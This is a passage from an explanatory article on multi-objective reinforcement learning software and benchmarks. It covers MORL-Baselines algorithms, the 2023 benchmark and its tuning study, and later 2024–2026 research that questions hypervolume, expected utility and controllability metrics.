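The tabular methods keep a table of estimates for every state and action. MO Q-learning stores one estimate per objective and combines them with the user's weights to choose an action. To get a set of policies, the experimenter runs it repeatedly with different weights, chosen at random or by Optimistic Linear Support. Optimistic Linear Support next tries weights at which two known policies tie, because a new policy could bring the largest gain there. If it had found policies with values (1, 5) and (5, 1), it would try equal weights. Pareto Q-learning instead stores a set of undominated value vectors for each action, so it learns all the policies at once. The library's version works only in deterministic tasks.

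Envelope and CAPQL each train a preference-conditioned policy, a single network that takes the user's weights for the objectives as input and should adjust its behaviour to match. The user can then request any trade-off without retraining. PGMORL keeps a population of separate policies. In each round, it predicts which pairs of policy and weights would improve the Pareto front most and trains those further.

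Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN) take a desired return for each objective as input instead of weights. The network learns from past episodes which actions led to which returns, then imitates the episodes that match the desired returns. Like Pareto Q-learning, PCN suits deterministic tasks, because it relies on the same actions always giving the same result.

GPI-LS uses generalised policy improvement. Given a user's weights, the agent estimates how well each of its learned policies would do after each possible action, then takes the action with the best estimate. This can work better than following any single policy. The algorithm also uses these estimates to choose which weights to train on next. GPI-PD adds a learned model of the environment, which produces simulated experience, and concentrates on the experiences that seem most useful.

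EUPG learns one policy for a known non-linear utility function under ESR. It considers both the rewards the agent has already collected in the current episode and those it can still expect. The fisherman needs this because whether he should go fishing depends on how much wood he has.

In the table, only Pareto Q-learning and PCN return a set of policies for users with non-linear utility functions, and both expect a deterministic task. The 2023 library therefore had no suitable algorithm for Roijers and colleagues' example of medical treatment, where outcomes are random, if the patients' utility functions were non-linear and unknown. Later releases filled smaller gaps. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of morl-baselines*, version 1.1.0 added support for continuous actions to PCN, and version 1.2.0, released in August 2025, added a three-objective version of PGMORL, which had previously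 handled only two.

The library also computes hypervolume, expected utility, maximum utility loss, IGD and sparsity during training, and sends them to a public website run by Weights & Biases. Each run's page records its settings, exact code version and hardware. The site also stores the fronts that the algorithms found. These may be the most useful part, because hypervolume depends heavily on the reference point, and readers can use a stored front to recompute it with a different point.

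### The 2023 benchmark

Felten and colleagues trained each multi-policy algorithm ten times, with different random seeds, on the tasks it supported. They plotted the average of each metric with a 95% confidence interval. The benchmark took about three months of computing on university clusters.

On the default Deep Sea Treasure, Pareto Q-learning and MO Q-learning (with weights chosen by GPI-LS) both reduced IGD and maximum utility loss to nearly zero, which means they recovered the true front. On the concave version, Pareto Q-learning again found the full front, but every form of MO Q-learning stalled because it depends on linear weights.

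On minecart, GPI-PD learned fastest and finished best on all the metrics. PCN beat Envelope there, even though PCN is designed for deterministic tasks and minecart's ore yields are random. GPI-PD's learned model was less useful on the lunar lander, highway-driving and robot-arm tasks, where GPI-PD and GPI-LS performed about equally well. Both outperformed Envelope and PCN on hypervolume and expected utility in those tasks.

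On half-cheetah, the two GPI algorithms scored best on hypervolume and expected utility, while PGMORL and CAPQL scored best on sparsity. Felten and colleagues took the sparsity scores as a sign of denser fronts, but a front can also score worse on sparsity because it is longer. Doubling every value in set A from the previous section would worsen its sparsity from 8 to 32, although all its users would be better off. The developers have since removed sparsity from the metrics that MORL-Baselines logs automatically.

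### Steps or minutes

Most of the benchmark's graphs plot performance against the number of steps the agent took in its environment, which makes PGMORL look poor. PGMORL trains its policies with PPO, a single-objective algorithm that needs many steps but little computation per step. For continuous actions, GPI-LS uses TD3, which learns more from each step by reusing old experience but takes more computing time per step. PGMORL takes far less time than GPI-LS to complete the same number of steps.

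Felten and colleagues therefore also plotted results against minutes of training. On a hopping robot with two objectives, PGMORL now performed well, though both GPI algorithms stayed ahead. On half-cheetah, the differences became less clear. On minecart, PCN caught up with the GPI algorithms. Steps are the better measure when they must be limited, as on a real robot that wears out, and minutes are better when the simulator is fast. Minutes also depend on the hardware and on how efficient the code is.

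PGMORL's use of PPO also complicates the comparison. Felten and colleagues expect that PGMORL would do better if it were rebuilt on TD3 or another newer algorithm, but they kept to the original paper's design. GPI-LS may therefore beat PGMORL partly because it uses TD3, and the benchmark cannot separate that effect from the effect of how GPI-LS handles several objectives. Felten and colleagues similarly suspect that Envelope tends to overestimate values because of the older algorithm it is built on.

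The paper's appendix says that the benchmark results are a proof of concept and not evidence of real performance differences, because ten runs were too few for statistically valid claims and most algorithms ran with default settings. The main text nevertheless says that GPI-PD "significantly outperforms" the others on minecart, and the abstract offers the results as guidelines for researchers. The appendix is the better guide to the rankings, at least where results are close. Its caution does not apply to the failure of linear methods on the concave front, which has a mathematical explanation and does not depend on tuning.

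### What tuning changed

Learning algorithms have many hyperparameters, which are settings the experimenter chooses before training, such as how quickly the network changes and how long the agent keeps exploring. Felten and three other researchers tested how much these settings matter in *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They automatically tuned 15 of them for Envelope, which had done badly on minecart.

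An optimisation program repeatedly used the results so far to choose a combination of settings, trained Envelope with it on three random seeds for 100,000 steps each, and recorded the average hypervolume. In 48 hours it tested 37 combinations, or 111 training runs. The researchers then trained Envelope with the best combination on ten new seeds for 400,000 steps each. The new seeds matter because the best of 37 combinations may have scored highest partly by luck on the three seeds used in the search.

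Envelope barely improved on any metric during training with default settings, but with tuned settings it improved on all of them and came close to GPI-PD, the winner of the earlier benchmark. Envelope also runs faster, so the gap was even smaller when the two were compared by running time. Its low rank on minecart had mostly been due to its default settings. But the researchers point out that the new comparison favors Envelope, because nobody had tuned GPI-PD.

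The most influential setting concerned the error that Envelope's network learns to reduce, which mixes two parts:

L = (1 − λ) × L_A + λ × L_B

L_A measures errors in the predicted value vectors, and L_B measures errors in their weighted sums. The share λ given to L_B grows during training. Combinations of settings with a high final λ tended to score better (a correlation of 0.68), so concentrating on the weighted sums helped on this task. Tau, which controls how quickly the network's training targets follow its latest estimates, had the second-strongest correlation, with lower values doing better (−0.62). These figures come from only 37 trials in which all 15 settings varied at once, so they are suggestions about what to try first.

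The search also depended on its reference point, which was −1 for each type of ore and −200 for fuel. The action that burns the most fuel in minecart uses 0.055 units, so a cart would need more than 3,600 such steps to use 200 units. An agent that collects no ore and burns almost no fuel already scores about 1 × 1 × 200 = 200, and wasting a whole unit of fuel lowers that by only 0.5%. The search therefore selected settings almost entirely by how much ore the cart brought back. Expected utility, which has no reference point, also rose, so the choice of reference point does not explain away the improvement. A closer reference point for fuel might still have led to different settings.

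The study doesn't show whether three search seeds are enough or whether the tuned settings would work on other tasks. If the settings don't transfer, a fair benchmark needs a separate search for each algorithm on each task. At 48 hours per search, 45 algorithm-task pairs would take 90 days, about as long as the entire 2023 benchmark.

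## How researchers use, extend and question the tools (2024 to 2026)

Since 2024, researchers have used MO-Gymnasium and MORL-Baselines mainly to test new methods on ready-made tasks and compare them with existing algorithms. They have handled the demands of tuning in different ways, which affects how much their comparisons prove.

### Tuned and default rivals

Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, introduced MORL-FB, which trains one agent on a much wider range of reward functions than users can produce by weighting the objectives. They expected the extra training to help the agent learn the trade-offs users want. They compared it with seven algorithms from MORL-Baselines, and also extended PGMORL's code from two objectives to as many as five. On six simulated-robot tasks, with 3 million steps and five seeds each, MORL-FB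 had the best or nearly the best hypervolume and average utility.

For PGMORL and CAPQL, Chen and colleagues mostly used the settings in the original papers. For algorithms without published settings, and for MORL-FB itself, they ran an automatic search of ten trials, which is small but fairer than leaving the rivals on default settings. For MORL-FB, the search selected a length of 300 for the internal vector that encodes the user's preference. In a separate test on a hopping robot with three objectives, MORL-FB's average utility was about 2,010 with a length of 300 and 2,360 with a length of 150. PD-MORL, a rival that had extra training data, scored 2,260 on the same task, so which of the two methods comes out ahead there depends on this one setting.

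Yan, Yin and Jin (2025) tested their method, LacaDM, on 16 MO-Gymnasium tasks with default settings. LacaDM is a diffusion model that learns to turn a random policy into a good one by removing noise step by step. They report that it beat the rival methods on hypervolume, sparsity and expected utility. Default settings make an experiment easy to repeat, but a rival may lose because its defaults suit the task badly, as Envelope did on minecart in 2023. LacaDM also learns from the records of problems that another algorithm, such as PCN, has already solved, so a fair count of its training experience would include those runs.

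Tuning may not make up for a short training run. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) presents a task built on MO-Gymnasium in which an agent draws a public transport line across a map of Xi'an or Amsterdam. Each objective is the share of one group's travel demand that the line meets, with 2 to 10 groups based on house prices. The researchers tuned all the algorithms with a 100-run search but stopped training at 30,000 steps. GPI-LS performed far worse than PCN and their own fairness-seeking variant of PCN. They acknowledge that the original GPI-LS experiments on larger tasks ran for more than 200,000 steps.

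Shah and Jeewa (2025) used the libraries to re-examine old methods in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*. They tuned MO Q-learning with linear weights and with the non-linear rule that Van Moffaert and colleagues had tried, and compared both with Pareto Q-learning over ten seeds. They found that the weighted methods often lost solutions they had already discovered, and that results depended heavily on the shape of the front. All three methods ended with similar hypervolumes on the concave Deep Sea Treasure, but the metric could hardly have separated them there. Linear weights can select only the two end treasures, and with Shah and Jeewa's discount factor of 0.9 and reference point of (0, −50), those two already cover about 97% of the front's hypervolume.

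LEMUR (July 2026) learns the objectives from preference feedback instead of taking them from a task's reward vector.

### One algorithm, two scores

Wizwand's *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning on Deep Sea Treasure* leaderboard lists PCN twice, with a hypervolume of 22,845.4 from a 2024 paper and 8.71 from a 2026 paper. The first score is about 2,600 times the second, but almost all of the difference comes from how the two teams set up and reported the test.

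The 8.71 comes from Chen and colleagues, whose table gives hypervolume in hundreds. PCN's score was therefore 871, and the leaderboard omits the factor of 100. Their reference point was (0, −50), and they give 992 as the best possible score. They can't have used the original treasure values, because the richest treasure, worth 124 and 19 steps away, would alone cover 124 × (50 − 19) = 3,844. They must have used smaller values, almost certainly those of MO-Gymnasium's default map, where the richest treasure is worth 23.7.

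The 22,845.4 comes from the transport paper, which used Deep Sea Treasure as a preliminary check. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* had already reported the same mean in 2022. It fits the original treasure values and a reference point of (0, −200), which give the full front a hypervolume of 22,855. The results of a weaker algorithm in the 2022 paper confirm these settings. That algorithm found only the two end treasures, which are worth 22,462 from that reference point, and its reported mean over five runs was 22,437.4, with a standard deviation of 49.2. Those figures match exactly if four runs scored 22,462 and the fifth took one step too many on the way to the richest treasure.

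The table moves from one set-up to the other, one change at a time.

| Treasure values | Reference point | Unit | Best possible hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (up to 124) | (0, −200) | 1 | 22,855 |
| Original (up to 124) | (0, −50) | 1 | 4,255 |
| Default (up to 23.7) | (0, −50) | 1 | 992 |
| Default (up to 23.7) | (0, −50) | 100 | 9.92 |

PCN reached 99.96% of the best possible score in the first set-up and 88% in the last. Even these percentages are not comparable, because an agent that always fetched the richest treasure would get 98% in the first set-up and 74% in the last. PCN's results also varied widely between seeds in the 2026 paper, with a mean of 871 and a standard deviation of 149.

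When scores differ by a factor of 2,600, a reader can at least tell that something is wrong, but smaller differences are easier to miss. Shah and Jeewa used the same reference point as Chen and colleagues, but with the original treasures and discounted returns, which makes their best possible score about 802. A reader could easily assume that a score of 790 from Shah and Jeewa and one of 870 from Chen and colleagues are on the same scale.

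### New tasks and faster training

Several newer tools cover cases that MO-Gymnasium leaves out. MOMAland (2024) provides tasks in which several agents can each have several objectives. BEAVER offers varied building-control tasks for testing a policy under different conditions. GraphAllocBench (2026) covers resource allocation and is meant for preference-conditioned policies.

Other developers have worked on speed. Chen and colleagues timed methods over 100,000 training steps on a single workstation and found that they took between 9 minutes and 3.6 hours. At that pace, a full run of 3 million steps would take between about 5 hours and 4.5 days. PGMORL was slower than GPI-LS in this test but much faster in the 2023 benchmark, so timings seem to depend heavily on the code and hardware. MO-Playground reports training 26 to 271 times faster than methods that run on ordinary processors (CPUs).

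De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, released PufferMO, a multi-objective version of the fast training library PufferLib. PufferMO can train an agent on 3 billion steps of Tetris in about 17 minutes. This figure is not directly comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, because a simple game takes much less computation to simulate than a robot, but the speed does make larger experiments practical. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect that slow tools have led researchers to test on a few simple tasks and to make their algorithms more complex to compensate for short training runs.

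### Two formulas called expected utility

PufferMO was built to study a weakness in the standard metrics. Hypervolume and the usual form of expected utility depend only on the set of results an agent produced, not on which weights led to which result. They therefore don't measure whether a preference-conditioned policy changes its behaviour as it should when the user changes the weights, a property its developers call controllability.

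Researchers now use two formulas for expected utility. The first, EU_best, is Zintgraf and colleagues' original, which credits each user with the best policy in the set. The second, EU_run, credits the user with the policy that the agent actually runs when it receives that user's weights:

EU_run = average over w of [w·v(w)]

Here v(w) is the return the agent obtains when given the weights w. The transport paper uses the first formula, which suits a stored collection of policies with known values, from which a user can pick. Chen and colleagues use the second formula and call it utility. It suits a single network that users can control only through the weights.

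Four imaginary agents that use the policies from sets A and B in the second section show the difference. The first agent runs (1, 5) when the weight on the first objective is below 0.5, (3, 3) when it is exactly 0.5, and (5, 1) when it is above 0.5. The second swaps (1, 5) and (5, 1). The third picks one of these three policies at random, and the fourth always runs (4, 4).

| Agent | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | EU_best | EU_run | Rank correlation |
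|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the weights | 13 | 4 | 4 | 0.87 |
| Reverses the weights | 13 | 4 | 2 | −0.87 |
| Picks at random | 13 | 4 | 3 | About 0 |
| Always runs (4, 4) | 16 | 4 | 4 | Undefined |

The first three agents have the same hypervolume and the same EU_best, although the second gives most users the opposite of what they asked for. EU_run reveals this problem, and the difference between EU_best and EU_run is the utility the average user loses because of poor control.

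Chen and colleagues' results on Deep Sea Treasure may contain a real case of high hypervolume with low utility. PD-MORL reached a hypervolume of 933 out of a possible 992, but its utility was 0.52 out of a possible 6.89. It did at least as well as MORL-FB for 69% of the weights. If the figures are right, PD-MORL had found good policies but used very bad ones for some of the remaining weights. The 0.52 could also be a misprint, since Envelope had a similar record against MORL-FB and its utility was 6.53.

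### Testing control in three games

The last column of the table shows the measure that de las Heras Molins and colleagues propose. For each objective, it is the rank correlation (Spearman's coefficient) between the tested weights and the resulting returns. A value of 1 means that a higher weight always brought a higher return, and −1 means that it always brought a lower one.

They compared three agents. PPO, the single-objective algorithm that PGMORL also uses, does not receive the weights. MOPPO is a multi-objective version whose network takes the weights as an input. The third agent is MOPPO without that input. The games were Tetris, a version of Snake with many snakes, and MOBA, a battle between two teams of five. Each game had three objectives, which in MOBA were to avoid dying, gain experience and destroy enemy towers.

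For each algorithm and game, the researchers trained 30 agents with different seeds and kept the best, judged by game performance and by return with equal weights. They then tested MOPPO with 30 evenly spaced sets of weights.

| Game | Metric | PPO | MOPPO without weights | MOPPO with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | Hypervolume | 1.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| MOBA | Expected utility | 2.31 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
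| Snake | Hypervolume | 1.17 | 0.31 | 1.02 |
| Snake | Expected utility | 1.99 | 1.76 | 1.97 |
| Tetris | Hypervolume | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Tetris | Expected utility | 5.68 | 5.71 | 5.82 |

PPO scored best on both metrics in MOBA and Snake, even though users cannot control it. Sparsity distinguished the controllable agent in every game, but gave it the worst score because its results were more spread out. Cosine similarity, which some earlier papers used to compare weights with returns, gave PPO and MOPPO the same score on Snake.

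The rank correlations were more informative. In Tetris, MOPPO scored between 0.70 and 0.87 on all three objectives. In MOBA, it scored 0.74 for experience and 0.52 for avoiding death, but only 0.06 for destroying towers, so changing that weight had almost no consistent effect. In Snake, it scored 0.96 for avoiding death but −0.66 for eating the remains of other snakes, which means the agent tended to eat fewer remains when a user gave that objective more weight.

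De las Heras Molins and colleagues conclude that the mainstream metrics don't measure controllability and can't always distinguish a controllable agent from an uncontrollable one. The imaginary agents above support this conclusion, but the MOBA result is weaker evidence because PPO was much better at the game. The researchers rescaled the returns so that the worst observed return on each objective was 0 and the best was 1, then set the reference point 0.1 below the worst. The highest possible hypervolume was therefore 1.1³ = 1.331. PPO scored 1.3302, so it must have come within about 10% of the best observed return on all three objectives at once.

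The objectives in MOBA therefore hardly conflicted, at least at the level of performance these agents reached. Almost any user would have been better off with PPO, however they weighted the objectives, so expected utility correctly measured how well off users are.

MOPPO without weights is a better comparison because it differs from the controllable agent only in not seeing the weights. The controllable agent beat it on hypervolume and expected utility in all three games. In MOBA the margins were small enough to be due to chance, especially since each score comes from one selected agent and doesn't reflect the variation across the 30 seeds.

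### The limits of rank correlation

Rank correlation ignores the quality of the results. An agent that performs terribly can score 1 if it does slightly better on whichever objective has more weight. Rank correlation also ignores how much the returns differ, so returns of 3.00, 3.01 and 3.02 score as well as 1, 3 and 5. In the table of imaginary agents, the first agent runs a best available policy for every user but scores only 0.87, because it gives the same result for many different weights. The fourth agent serves users equally well on average but has no score.

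With three or more objectives, even a perfect agent can have a negative correlation between the weight on an objective and the return on it. Suppose the only two policies have returns of (10, 10, 0) and (5, 0, 20). A user with weights (0.4, 0.6, 0) should get the first policy, which is worth 10 to them, against 2 for the second. A user with weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) should get the second, which is worth 12.5 to them, against 5 for the first. The second user puts more weight on the first objective than the first user does (0.5 against 0.4), but the correct return on it is lower (5 against 10).

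The −0.66 in Snake could therefore mean that the agent responded wrongly, or that the objectives interact in this way. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem with the reward design, which gives a tenth as much reward for eating remains as for eating food. EU_run would help to distinguish these explanations, because the agent is responding wrongly if users would be better off with a policy it ran for other weights.
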